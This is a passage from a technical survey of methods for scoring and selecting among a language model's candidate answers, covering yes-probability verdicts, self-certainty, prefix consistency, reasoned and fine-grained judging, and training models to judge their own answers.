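Within each question, the wrong candidates outscore every correct one, so best-of-N picks a wrong answer both times, while picking at random is right half the time on average. The pooled AUROC still looks respectable at 0.64. Pooling the ten candidates gives 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, and the correct one scores higher in 16 of them. All 16 compare a correct answer to question A with a wrong answer to question B.

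A yes probability that only reflects question A being easier than question B can help decide which questions to pass to a human, but not which answer to choose. A score can have a high AUROC without depending on the answer at all. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict, before it answered a trivia question, whether it would get it right. The prediction separated the questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. Since all candidate answers to a question would share the same prediction, it would rank them no better than chance.

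A model's scores can also be perfectly calibrated without helping it choose between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it scores every answer to an easy question at 0.95 and every answer to a hard one at 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated, but two answers to the same question always get the same score.

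Pooling scores across questions can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.50 on one question, and the correct answer scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.20 on another. The judge picks correctly both times, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the wrong answer to the first question outscores the correct answer to the second.

### Ranking answers to the same question

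To avoid this problem, Taubenfeld and colleagues counted only pairs of answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question from nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two broader sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. After each answer they appended a short request to rate it 0 or 1, and used the probability of "1" as the score. The table shows how often the correct answer in a pair scored higher:

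| Score | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 62.3% |
| Length-averaged likelihood | 59.0% |
| Written rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% |
| Written rating of 0 or 1 | 52.2% |

The yes probability ranked answers best of the four, but its 62.3% is not far above the 50% of a coin toss. If a model gets a question right half the time, the best-of-2 formula gives 56% accuracy for returning the higher-scoring of two candidates, compared with 50% for a random pick and 75% for a perfect judge. The written rating of 0 or 1 ranked answers worst, even though it was the best calibrated of the four after rescaling.

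With Gemma2-9B, a Google model, on competition mathematics, the higher-scoring of two answers was more likely to be the correct one when the gap between their scores was larger.

The scores also seem to reflect flaws that a reader can see. Two doctoral students read 90 answers without knowing the scores or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations, in 67% of the answers with relatively low scores and 33% of those with relatively high ones.

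A weak score like this may be more useful for weighting a vote than for picking a single winner. The yes probabilities for different answers were often very similar, so using them directly as weights gives almost the same result as an ordinary vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues enlarged the differences with a temperature T:

weight of a candidate = exp(score / T)

Suppose one correct candidate scores 0.99 and three candidates with the same wrong answer score 0.96 each. If the scores themselves are the weights, the wrong answer wins by 2.88 to 0.99. With T at 0.02, the correct candidate weighs about 4.5 times as much as each wrong one, so it wins by 4.5 to 3. As T approaches zero, the rule returns the highest-scoring candidate, and at very high T it becomes a majority vote.

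With T tuned on a tenth of the questions, a weighted vote over ten answers was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6 answers on average. With the unscaled probabilities as weights, it matched a plain vote over 14.8. At ten answers each, the tuned vote was only 1.1% more accurate than the plain vote in relative terms, or less than one percentage point if the plain vote is right 70% of the time.

### Self-certainty

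Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that, like likelihood, needs no second question. Likelihood uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Self-certainty uses the probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary and measures how far they are from being equal:

self-certainty at one position = −(1 / V) × sum of log(V × p) over all tokens

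The candidate's score is its average self-certainty over all positions. Self-certainty is zero at a position where every token is equally likely. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model writes one with a probability of 0.70. If the other three have 0.10 each, self-certainty is 0.43. If they have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.32 because two of them have almost no probability, even though the likelihood of the written token is the same.

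Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on Llama-3.1-8B. When they used it to pick answers to mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates. When they used average likelihood instead, accuracy levelled off or fell beyond 16. Average likelihood tended to favour long responses and ones that never reached an answer. Some of these repeated themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

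Majority voting beat self-certainty wherever the answers could be compared. On a set of competition problems, a single usable answer was right 49.1% of the time, the answer with the highest self-certainty out of 64 was right 56.7% of the time, and the majority vote was right 63.4% of the time. Giving more votes to candidates with a higher self-certainty rank raised the vote's accuracy to 64.1%. Self-certainty is more useful for computer code, where each candidate is usually different and a vote is impossible. There it beat greedy decoding on both models tested.

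### Newer reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering are a harder test, since a candidate answer may follow many thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on five open reasoning models, using three recent mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-style science problems, with 64 or 128 attempts per problem. They computed the AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong attempts, then averaged the results.

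The researchers' own score, prefix consistency, doesn't use the model's verdict. The program cuts off an attempt after 75% of its tokens and has the model write the rest again. If the new ending reaches the same answer, the attempt gets a higher score. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached the same answer again 66% of the time when its first answer was right and 22% of the time when it was wrong.

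The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four sets of problems. Tail confidence is a version of self-certainty that covers only about the last 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Yes probability | Self-certainty | Tail confidence | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
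| Nemotron2-9B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and problem set, the yes probability averaged 0.57. Tail confidence also averaged 0.57, self-certainty 0.51, and prefix consistency 0.69. The yes probability fell below 0.5 in five combinations. It was the best score in three, all with Nemotron2-9B, where it reached 0.72 on the 2025 AIME. A developer who tested only one model could easily misjudge the method.

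Some of the models could write formatting tokens or further reasoning before the digit that gave the verdict, and Iwase and colleagues read the probability at that digit. The results may therefore be better or worse than those of a strict one-token test.

The larger GPT-OSS model had a lower AUROC than the smaller one, although Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better judges. The two models were tested on slightly different problems, because a problem counts only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. For a stronger model, those tend to be harder problems.

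The figures from Iwase and colleagues also cannot be compared directly with the 62.3% from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who counted every pair of right and wrong answers equally. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers has 225 pairs, while one with a single right answer among 30 has 29, so the second question counts for much less. Iwase and colleagues gave every problem the same weight, including those where the right answer was rare and voting was most likely to fail.

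### Testing an answer without asking for a verdict

Prefix consistency gives an attempt one of only two scores, depending on whether the answer came back. Its AUROC for a problem therefore follows directly from how often right and wrong answers come back:

AUROC = 0.5 + (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers) ÷ 2

For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, this gives 0.5 + (0.66 − 0.22) ÷ 2, or 0.72. With only two possible scores, many candidates tie for first place, so the method works better for weighting votes than for best-of-N.

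A weighted vote can pick the right answer even when that answer is in the minority. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the vote counts an attempt only if its answer comes back. If s is the share of attempts that are right, the right answer gets s × 0.66 votes per attempt and the wrong one gets (1 − s) × 0.22. With enough attempts, the right answer wins if s is above 25%, whereas in a plain vote, s must be above 50%. Iwase and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two possible answers.

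Prefix consistency takes more computation per attempt, because the model has to write part of each solution again, while a yes probability requires only one forward pass. It can still save computation because the vote needs fewer attempts. It came within 1% of the plain vote's full gain over a single attempt with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those in the rewritten endings. The votes weighted by yes probability used unscaled scores, which probably put them at a disadvantage, but rescaling would not have changed the scores' AUROC.

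Another way to test an answer is to change the question instead of the reasoning. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) does this for ARC puzzles, which have nothing to do with ARC-Challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Rotating all the grids or swapping two colours throughout gives a puzzle that looks different but has an equivalent solution. The model computes the likelihood of each candidate, changed in the same way, in every version of the puzzle, and the program multiplies the results. With invented numbers:

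| Candidate | Original | Rotated | Recoloured | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0012 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

A has the higher likelihood in the original puzzle and the higher average across all three likelihoods, 0.24 to 0.20. B wins on the product, because a single very low likelihood makes a candidate's product small. Using the product protects against answers that look good only because of how the puzzle is presented.

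The approach requires tasks that can be changed in ways that change the answer predictably. This is easy with grids but harder with word problems, where the worked solution would need rewriting along with the question. The approach also reuses less of the KV cache than a set of yes-or-no verdicts does. The versions of a puzzle differ from the first grid onwards, so the model has to process each one separately, although all the candidates for one version can share that computation.

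## Reasoning before the verdict, repeated verdicts and finer scales

A judge that writes a chain of thought before its verdict can redo a calculation or test a claim in writing, which it can't do if it has to answer at once. Writing out the reasoning takes far more computation and changes what the yes probability measures.

### What one forward pass can miss

A model has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass gives it a fixed number of steps to reach a verdict, however hard the problem is. It processes every token of the candidate during that pass and may detect an error such as "10 × 0.8 = 9" where it occurs. Omissions are harder to catch. The solution to Tim's cable problem that overlooks the word "each" contains no arithmetic errors. To reject it, the model has to work out that the two services cost $20 together and $16 after the discount, not $8 as the candidate concludes. Neither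 20 nor 16 appears in the candidate, so the model has to compute both within its layers.

If the judge writes "$10 each, so $20 for both", it can use the 20 when generating every later token. Each written token also gets its own pass through all the layers, so 300 tokens of reasoning give the judge 300 more passes. A strong model may not need them for a problem as small as Tim's, but it probably does for a long proof or a change to a large program.

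Even in a single pass, the judge's internal activations also hold usable evidence of errors that its yes probability doesn't reflect. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of three open models at the moment of the verdict. When the 5% of answers that looked most likely to be wrong were flagged, the probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the yes probability did (median 7.4) on GSM8K and harder competition problems. However, the probe needs labelled answers for training, and it did worse when those answers came from a different set of problems.

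### Averaging over several lines of reasoning

A reasoned verdict depends on which reasoning the judge happens to write. One attempt may catch the missing "each" and the next may overlook it. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K separate chains of thought for a candidate and average the yes probabilities that follow them:

score = (1 / K) × sum of p(yes | problem, candidate, reasoning k), for k from 1 to K

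The averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in any one chain, but not of one that recurs in nearly all of them.

An early form of *self-verification* already repeated its checks. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), the program hides one of the numbers in the problem, states a candidate's answer as a fact, and has the model recover the hidden number. With Tim's problem, it could hide the $60 and state that he saves $42. The new subscriptions cost $26, so the model should get $68, which shows that $42 is wrong. With $34, it should get the correct $60. A single check often gave several candidates the same score, so the program repeated it and counted the successes. But if the model overlooks "each" again, it will put the new subscriptions at $18, add $42, and get $60, so the wrong answer will pass the check.

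### Why the verdict becomes nearly certain

The judge's reasoning usually determines its verdict. After "the bundle should cost $16, so this solution is wrong", almost the only sensible continuation is "No". The probability of "yes" then mostly reflects whether "yes" fits the reasoning just written, not how likely that reasoning is to be right. The evidence for whether it is right is how often other attempts reach the same conclusion.

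Suppose that the judge's reasoning ends in "yes" 80% of the time for a correct candidate and 40% of the time for a wrong one, and that each verdict is then practically certain. The number of verdicts makes a large difference:

| Verdicts per candidate | Correct candidate scores higher | Tie | Wrong candidate scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 8 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

This also explains why counting the "yes" verdicts works well too, as Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. If every probability is close to 0 or 1, the average probability nearly equals the share of "yes" verdicts.

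Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the narrowing directly. Their judges either scored a response from 1 to 9 or chose the better of two responses. The table shows the average standard deviation of the judge's probabilities over the possible verdicts, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Judge and task | With reasoning | Without |
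|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The spread that reasoning removed had been useful. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time and its average scores were compared, it preferred the better response 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. For GPT-4o the difference was only 0.6 points. Reasoning helped when Llama chose directly between two responses. The judgements were mostly about which response people prefer. The judge wrote only one brief explanation each time, so reasoning removed the spread within a verdict without adding any between verdicts. Reasoning should do worst under these conditions.

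Verdict probabilities can be so extreme that a normalised score rounds to 1.0 or 0.0. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, examined 153 verdicts by Gemma and Qwen models and found that the losing word had a median probability of one in ten billion. The study therefore used log-odds, which still distinguish nearly equal scores. It is less clear whether such tiny differences help to rank candidates. After a chain of thought, they may reflect little more than how bluntly the judge phrased its conclusion.

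Repeating the verdict doesn't always restore the spread either. Song and colleagues collected 64 reasoned verdicts on each of a set of GSM8K answers from the Qwen-1.5 models. For the bigger models, nearly all 64 verdicts agreed on most answers. More verdicts on those answers would add almost no information, whether or not the judge was right. The sampling settings, which cut off unlikely tokens, probably contributed to the agreement.

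### Immediate and reasoned verdicts compared

Reasoning seems to make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checked whether judges prefer the same answer when they score two answers separately and when they see both together. Judges told to skip their explanation were generally less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Consistent judges can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes them more accurate.

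For correctness, the broadest comparison comes from Song and colleagues, who tested 21 models on GSM8K in 2024. All were base models, trained only to continue text. Each wrote 128 answers per question and judged every answer once by each method. The first method took the probability of "Correct" with no reasoning and kept the answers that scored above the 80th percentile for their question. In the second, the model wrote a justification of up to 50 words and then a verdict, and the program kept the answers judged correct. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-1.5:

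| Model | Accuracy of all answers | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoned verdict | Answers that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.2% | +7.46 | +3.98 | +9.02 |
| 14B | 63.9% | −6.09 | +1.79 | −5.73 |
| 32B | 70.3% | −2.30 | +3.07 | −1.87 |
| 72B | 74.6% | +4.61 | +3.43 | +5.70 |

The immediate probability was the riskier method, and a user could not have predicted the 14B model's poor result from any trend in model size. Still, it gained more than the reasoned verdict in 17 of the 21 models. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it kept only the best-scoring fifth of the answers, whereas a single yes-or-no verdict can't be made stricter. Averaging several reasoned verdicts would have allowed a stricter selection, but Song and colleagues had the resources for only one per answer.

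The 14B model's failure came from its highest scores. Keeping only the top 30% of its answers to each question lowered accuracy by 2 points, and keeping only the top 20% lowered it by about 6. Using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 instead raised accuracy by 2.4 points. High scores therefore generally indicated better answers, except that the very highest within a question indicated worse ones. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so it would probably have done badly with this judge.

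The two methods often disagreed about which answers were good, so combining them could help. For the 7B model, answers that passed both filters were more accurate than those that passed either one. Also requiring a high reasoned score on a 1-to-10 scale raised the gain slightly further, to 9.12 points. But combining filters can't make up for a harmful one, as the 14B and 32B models show, and adding more filters sometimes reduced the gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, filtering by the probability of "Correct" alone gained 4.34 points, while using all three filters gained 2.96.

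When models reasoned before scoring answers from 1 to 10, every model examined gave 10 most often, so many answers tied for the top score.

### A scale with twenty levels

Ties are less of a problem if the program reads the probabilities of all the scores instead of only the score the judge writes. Kwok and colleagues built their method around this idea. In July 2026 they replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale of 20 levels, from "incorrect" to "correct". The judge sees the task and two candidates, analyses both, and rates each. The program then computes each candidate's expected score:

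score = (1 / (C × K)) × sum of p(level g | criterion c, repeat k) × value of level g

The sum runs over all 20 levels, C criteria and K repeats. Letters stand for the levels so that each level is a single token.

Suppose the judge is torn between a few levels for each of two candidates (with invented numbers):

| | Level 10 | Level 15 | Level 18 | Most likely level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
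| Candidate A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 15 | 15.7 |
| Candidate B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 15 | 13.3 |

A judge that writes down its most likely score gives both candidates 15, but the expected score puts A ahead. A finer scale also lets a judge express a mild reservation. After reasoning that one candidate is "slightly cleaner", a yes-or-no judge may still assign near-certain probability to yes for both, whereas a judge with a 20-level scale can shift some probability up or down a level.

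Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, the collection of computing tasks, by counting how often a successful run scored higher than a failed run at the same task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each change helped:

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest scale to 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

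The three criteria were that the run met all the requirements, that its output had the expected form, and that the logs showed no signs of failure. Splitting the question this way keeps the judge from basing its verdict on whichever aspect stands out most. The improvements can't be added together, because each row varies one setting and starts from a different baseline.

An ordinary judge, which wrote a single score for each run, gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons. Averaging 16 of its evaluations cut this to 5.5%, while the expected scores never tied. But breaking a tie helps only if the finer score tends to favor the better run. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a five-level scale ranked the successful run first 12 times, tied 88 times and was never wrong. With expected scores on the same scale, it was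 right 69 times and wrong 31 times. With 20 levels, it was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have made the first judge right about 56 times, so the probabilities behind the expected scores were informative, though far from decisive.

Immediate yes probabilities had the opposite problem in robotics. Kwok and colleagues compared their expected score on 20 levels with a method that uses the probability of "True" on videos of robots at work. The probability of "True" often reached 1.0 almost at once and stayed there, even in attempts that later failed. Its rank correlation with the order of the steps was 0.565, compared with 0.966 for the expected score. This test measured progress through a task, which a yes-or-no question isn't well suited to capture.

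Most of this work is cross-verification. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged runs by GPT-5.5 and several Claude models, so the results are limited evidence of how well a model would rate its own runs on the same scale. The method also needs token probabilities, which many of the strongest models don't provide. To get around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and assign the scores. With one evaluation, this reached 80.1% pairwise accuracy, against 74.9% for the whole-number scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself. With 16 evaluations, the lead shrank to about two points. A developer could do the same with a model that withholds its probabilities while reasoning, but the final score would come from a different model.

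### The cost of comparing candidates

Because the judge rates candidates in pairs, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a pivot tournament. It starts by arranging the N candidates in a random ring, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference for one position. The k candidates that do best become pivots. The judge then compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The tournament needs at most this many comparisons:

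N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1) / 2

For 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74. The difference between two candidates' scores determines how much of a win each one gets, and the candidate with the highest average returns as the answer. On Terminal-Bench, with 20 runs per task, the totals were:

| Method | Comparisons over all tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
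| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Using one pivot gave nearly nine-tenths of the gain from comparing every pair and took a fifth of the comparisons. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the remaining 1.6 points amount to one or two tasks.

The main experiments use three criteria and eight repeats, so one comparison takes 24 evaluations, each of which covers two complete runs. At these settings, the 74 comparisons would need up to 1,776 evaluations per task. The yes-or-no method needs 20 short verdicts for the same candidates.

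### Scores that bunch together

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned how much these fine distinctions mean. They applied the method to 180 runs on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, five for each of 36 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest scores was 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. The top-scoring run succeeded in 24 of the 36 tasks.

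The bunching looks worse than it is. Kwok and colleagues turn the two candidates' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into a preference:

preference for A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Since the scores can differ by at most 1, the preference can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A lead of nearly four levels out of 20 gives a preference of just 0.55. The 180 scores all lay between 0.35 and 0.63, as expected if they are averages of such preferences. Stretching them over a wider range would make the gaps look larger without changing any ranking. The important question is whether a gap of 0.02 would persist in a second round of evaluations, and we can't tell that from the distribution alone.

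Sun and colleagues also had the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, write its scores as text, so their test did not use the token probabilities central to the original method. A version that used them, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash verifying its own runs, picked a successful run in about 28 of the 36 tasks. It did better than the text-scoring version, but the two used different judges.

Their own alternative has agents gather evidence. One agent breaks a run down into claims. Another lists requirements from the task description without seeing what the run's author wrote about it, so that the author can't weaken them. Further agents then run tests in a copy of the finished workspace and review the results. Each candidate gets a verdict on a short scale from "refuted" to "verified", and anything the agents can't check counts as unverified. One program for finding eigenvalues had passed the benchmark's tests, but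 the agents tried it on 4,083 matrices and found one for which it gave a wrong result. A judge that only reads the code would have had to spot a rounding error in a mathematically correct formula.

With GPT-5.6 Luna in every role, the method succeeded in 30 of the 36 tasks, six more than the text-scoring baseline with the same model but only about two more than DeepSeek's self-verification. The way tasks were counted also favored the method. A task counted as solved if any of the candidates tied for first succeeded, and ties are much more likely with a handful of possible verdicts than with continuous scores. A user who must return one candidate would sometimes pick a wrong one from the tie. When Sun and colleagues attached the system to a working agent, the agent took about ten times as long.

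### Would more candidates be a better use of the compute?

Instead of paying for reasoned verdicts, a user could sample more candidates and take a vote. Singhi and colleagues compared the two at equal cost. If a verdict takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost of S solutions with V verdicts each, measured in solutions, is:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

The main judge was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for judging, and its verdicts could be twice as long as the solutions. At that length, generating a solution and judging it 32 times takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions without judging them. Eight judged solutions therefore take as much compute as a vote over 520 unjudged ones.

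The judge needed eight times as much total computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, even though it used only a quarter as many solutions. Beating the vote's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation, and on the test set of 128 competition problems, that gain is about five problems at most. Without special training, the judge needed even more computation.

Verdicts become worthwhile once adding solutions no longer improves voting, which happened here at around 128 solutions. They helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is more often in the minority. As available compute grows, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of verdicts per solution. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, with 200 candidates and up to 50 verdicts each, is at the high-compute end of this range.

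The formula also shows why the immediate yes probability can be worth using even if it is a weak score. The verdict takes one output token, compared with 400 for the solution, so λ is 0.0025 and the verdict adds almost no compute beyond processing the prompt.

Later work suggests that judging solutions one at a time is a poor use of reasoning. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, showed the judge up to 16 solutions at once and had it pick the best. They used 256 recent competition problems, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged its own solutions, shortened to summaries. With 64 solutions per problem, the results were:

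| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| Reasoned yes-or-no verdicts | 69.1% |
| Picking the best from a group | 72.1% |
| The same, repeated eight times with a vote | 73.4% |
| Coverage | 85.2% |

Yes-or-no verdicts beat the vote by about two problems, although the judge had to write at least 64 chains of thought per problem. Picking from groups took only five chains, one for each of the four groups of 16 and one for the four winners. The judge's instructions for picking were to sort the solutions by final answer, so it could also see which answer was most common and combine that with its own assessment.

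Toshniwal and colleagues then compared equal budgets, with either 2N solutions and a vote, or N solutions and N rounds of picking:

| N | QwQ-32B: vote | QwQ-32B: picking | DeepSeek-R1: vote | DeepSeek-R1: picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

Judging helped here at much smaller compute budgets than Singhi and colleagues had found. The models and problems differ, so the improvement can't all be due to the format, but QwQ's small gain from yes-or-no verdicts suggests that the format mattered. Picking does take longer from start to finish, because it can't begin until the solutions are complete.

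Answers can't be put to a vote in computer code and most agent tasks, so the alternative that takes less compute is a single attempt by the best available model. Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models on a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The models fixed 76.1% of the bugs on average, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, fixed 76.8%. The attempts their judge chose fixed 78.2%, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded for 84.4% of the bugs.

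## Training a model to judge its own answers

If a model hasn't been trained to judge answers, the probability it assigns to "yes" is a by-product of learning to continue text or hold a conversation. A developer with enough candidate answers marked right or wrong can train the model to give the verdict directly. This usually makes its verdicts much more reliable on problems like those in the training set, but the improvement is less dependable on other problems.

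### Fine-tuning on "Yes" and "No"

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained verdicts the way developers train any other text. Each example consisted of a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", followed by the right verdict. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one example is:

verdict loss = −log p(right verdict | problem, solution, question)

If a solution is wrong, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives "No" a probability of 20% and 0.11 when it gives "No" a probability of 90%. Half of the examples were correct solutions and half were wrong, so the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

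Because the verdict is ordinary text, the model can practise writing solutions at the same time:

total loss = verdict loss + λ × loss on writing correct solutions

For school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/4. Some practice at solving problems improved the model's verdicts, but too much made them worse. Training on reasoned verdicts also raised the coverage of the model's own solutions.

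When it answered "Yes" or "No" immediately, the trained judge did about as well as a conventional verifier, which outputs a number, or slightly better. Training it to reason before the verdict helped much more, but required examples of good reasoning. To get them, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, compare each solution with a correct one, and kept the explanations that ended in the right verdict. Without a correct solution to compare with, many poor explanations would have passed this filter, because a guess is right half the time. The judge in training never saw the correct solution.

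In Tim's cable problem, the conventional verifier gave the wrong $42 solution a score of 0.999. The judge that reasoned before answering gave it 0.0015, its average probability of "yes" over several chains of thought.

On GSM8K, a single attempt was right 73% of the time, and best-of-16 with this judge reached 93.4%. On harder competition problems, best-of-32 raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although the judge had been trained only on school mathematics. Both results are cross-verification, because a fine-tuned Gemma model judged solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

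Experiments on two word puzzles, one of which was sorting words alphabetically, came closer to self-verification. A fine-tuned copy of a small Gemma model judged the original model's solutions, which raised average accuracy from 5% to 45.3%. But for these puzzles, a program could write flawless explanations to train the judge on, which is impossible for most tasks.

### Reading a score from the end of the answer

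*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) omits the verification question. After the model finishes its answer, the program reads the probability the model assigns to a particular next token. The model otherwise never uses this token, which might be a marker reserved for images. Training makes the token more likely after correct answers.

The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions, a checker compares the final answers with an answer key, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. If we treat the verdict as something to reward in this way, the best possible model satisfies a known equation:

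reward = β × log(p_new ÷ p_old) + β × log Z

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to a verdict token. Z is the sum of p_old × exp(reward ÷ β) over all tokens.

Z is normally hard to compute, but here it is almost exactly 1. Tokens that aren't verdicts get no reward, so together they contribute their total probability, which is nearly 1. The verdict token that matches the truth gets a reward of 1, so it contributes p_old × exp(1 ÷ β). With β at 0.1, the second factor is about 22,000, so Z stays near 1 only if the verdict token is extremely unlikely to begin with. "Yes" could have a probability of up to about 1 in 8,000 after a finished answer, which would add 2.7 to the sum. The unused token in the Qwen models has a log-probability of about −23, or 1 in 10 billion, and adds only 0.000002.

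The log-probability of the unused token is also nearly the same after every answer in the original model. A program can therefore treat it as a constant, and the score becomes:

score = 0.1 × (log p(token) + 23)

A correct answer should score 1, which means the token has a log-probability of −13, or a probability of about 1 in 440,000. A wrong answer should score 0, which means the token stays as unlikely as before. A score above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

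During training, Yang and colleagues add a squared-error loss to the usual reinforcement learning:

added loss = 0.1 × (score − label)²

The label is 1 if the answer key confirms the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Right and wrong answers carry equal total weight, however many of each the model produces. The scores also make up a tenth of the reinforcement learning signal that determines which solutions the model learns to favour.

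The "yes" token has a probability of only 1 in 440,000 during training because the same model is still learning to solve problems, and such a tiny target leaves its other predictions almost untouched. When the researchers instead trained the token's probability towards 1 after correct answers, the model became noticeably worse at solving problems.

Computing the score takes only one extra forward pass for one token, because the whole answer is already in the KV cache. It adds no computation during training, because the program already calculates the log-probabilities of each answer. A commercial interface that lists only the 20 most likely tokens would almost certainly omit the token needed for the score.

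The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on sets of competition mathematics problems. Balanced accuracy is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions the model accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so a model that accepts everything gets zero.

| Starting model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LaSeR | Balanced accuracy of verdicts, ordinary | Balanced accuracy of verdicts, LaSeR |
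|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

The ordinary models had an advantage in this test because the prompt told them to write out an evaluation before their verdict. The trained score beat them even though it used no reasoning. For the two 7B models, it also matched a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model.

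Yang and colleagues chose among candidates by weighting each one's vote by its score, which beat a plain majority vote on two sets of problems. They did not test returning the single highest-scoring answer. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how well that would work, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

### Scoring a solution while the model writes it

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can score a solution at any point, which makes it possible to save compute by stopping a bad solution before it is finished. The method inserts a special token, and a small added network turns the model's internal state at that token into a score between 0 and 1.

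A LoRA adapter is active only for the special token, so, as with Activated LoRA, the model writes its solutions exactly as before and the judge can reuse the KV cache. In every layer, the special token attends to the stored keys and values for the whole solution. A simpler version without the adapter, which trained only the small network on the model's final layer, did worse.

Training needs a target for every token, but the answer key says only whether the final answer is right. Zhuang and colleagues fill in the rest with a straight line:

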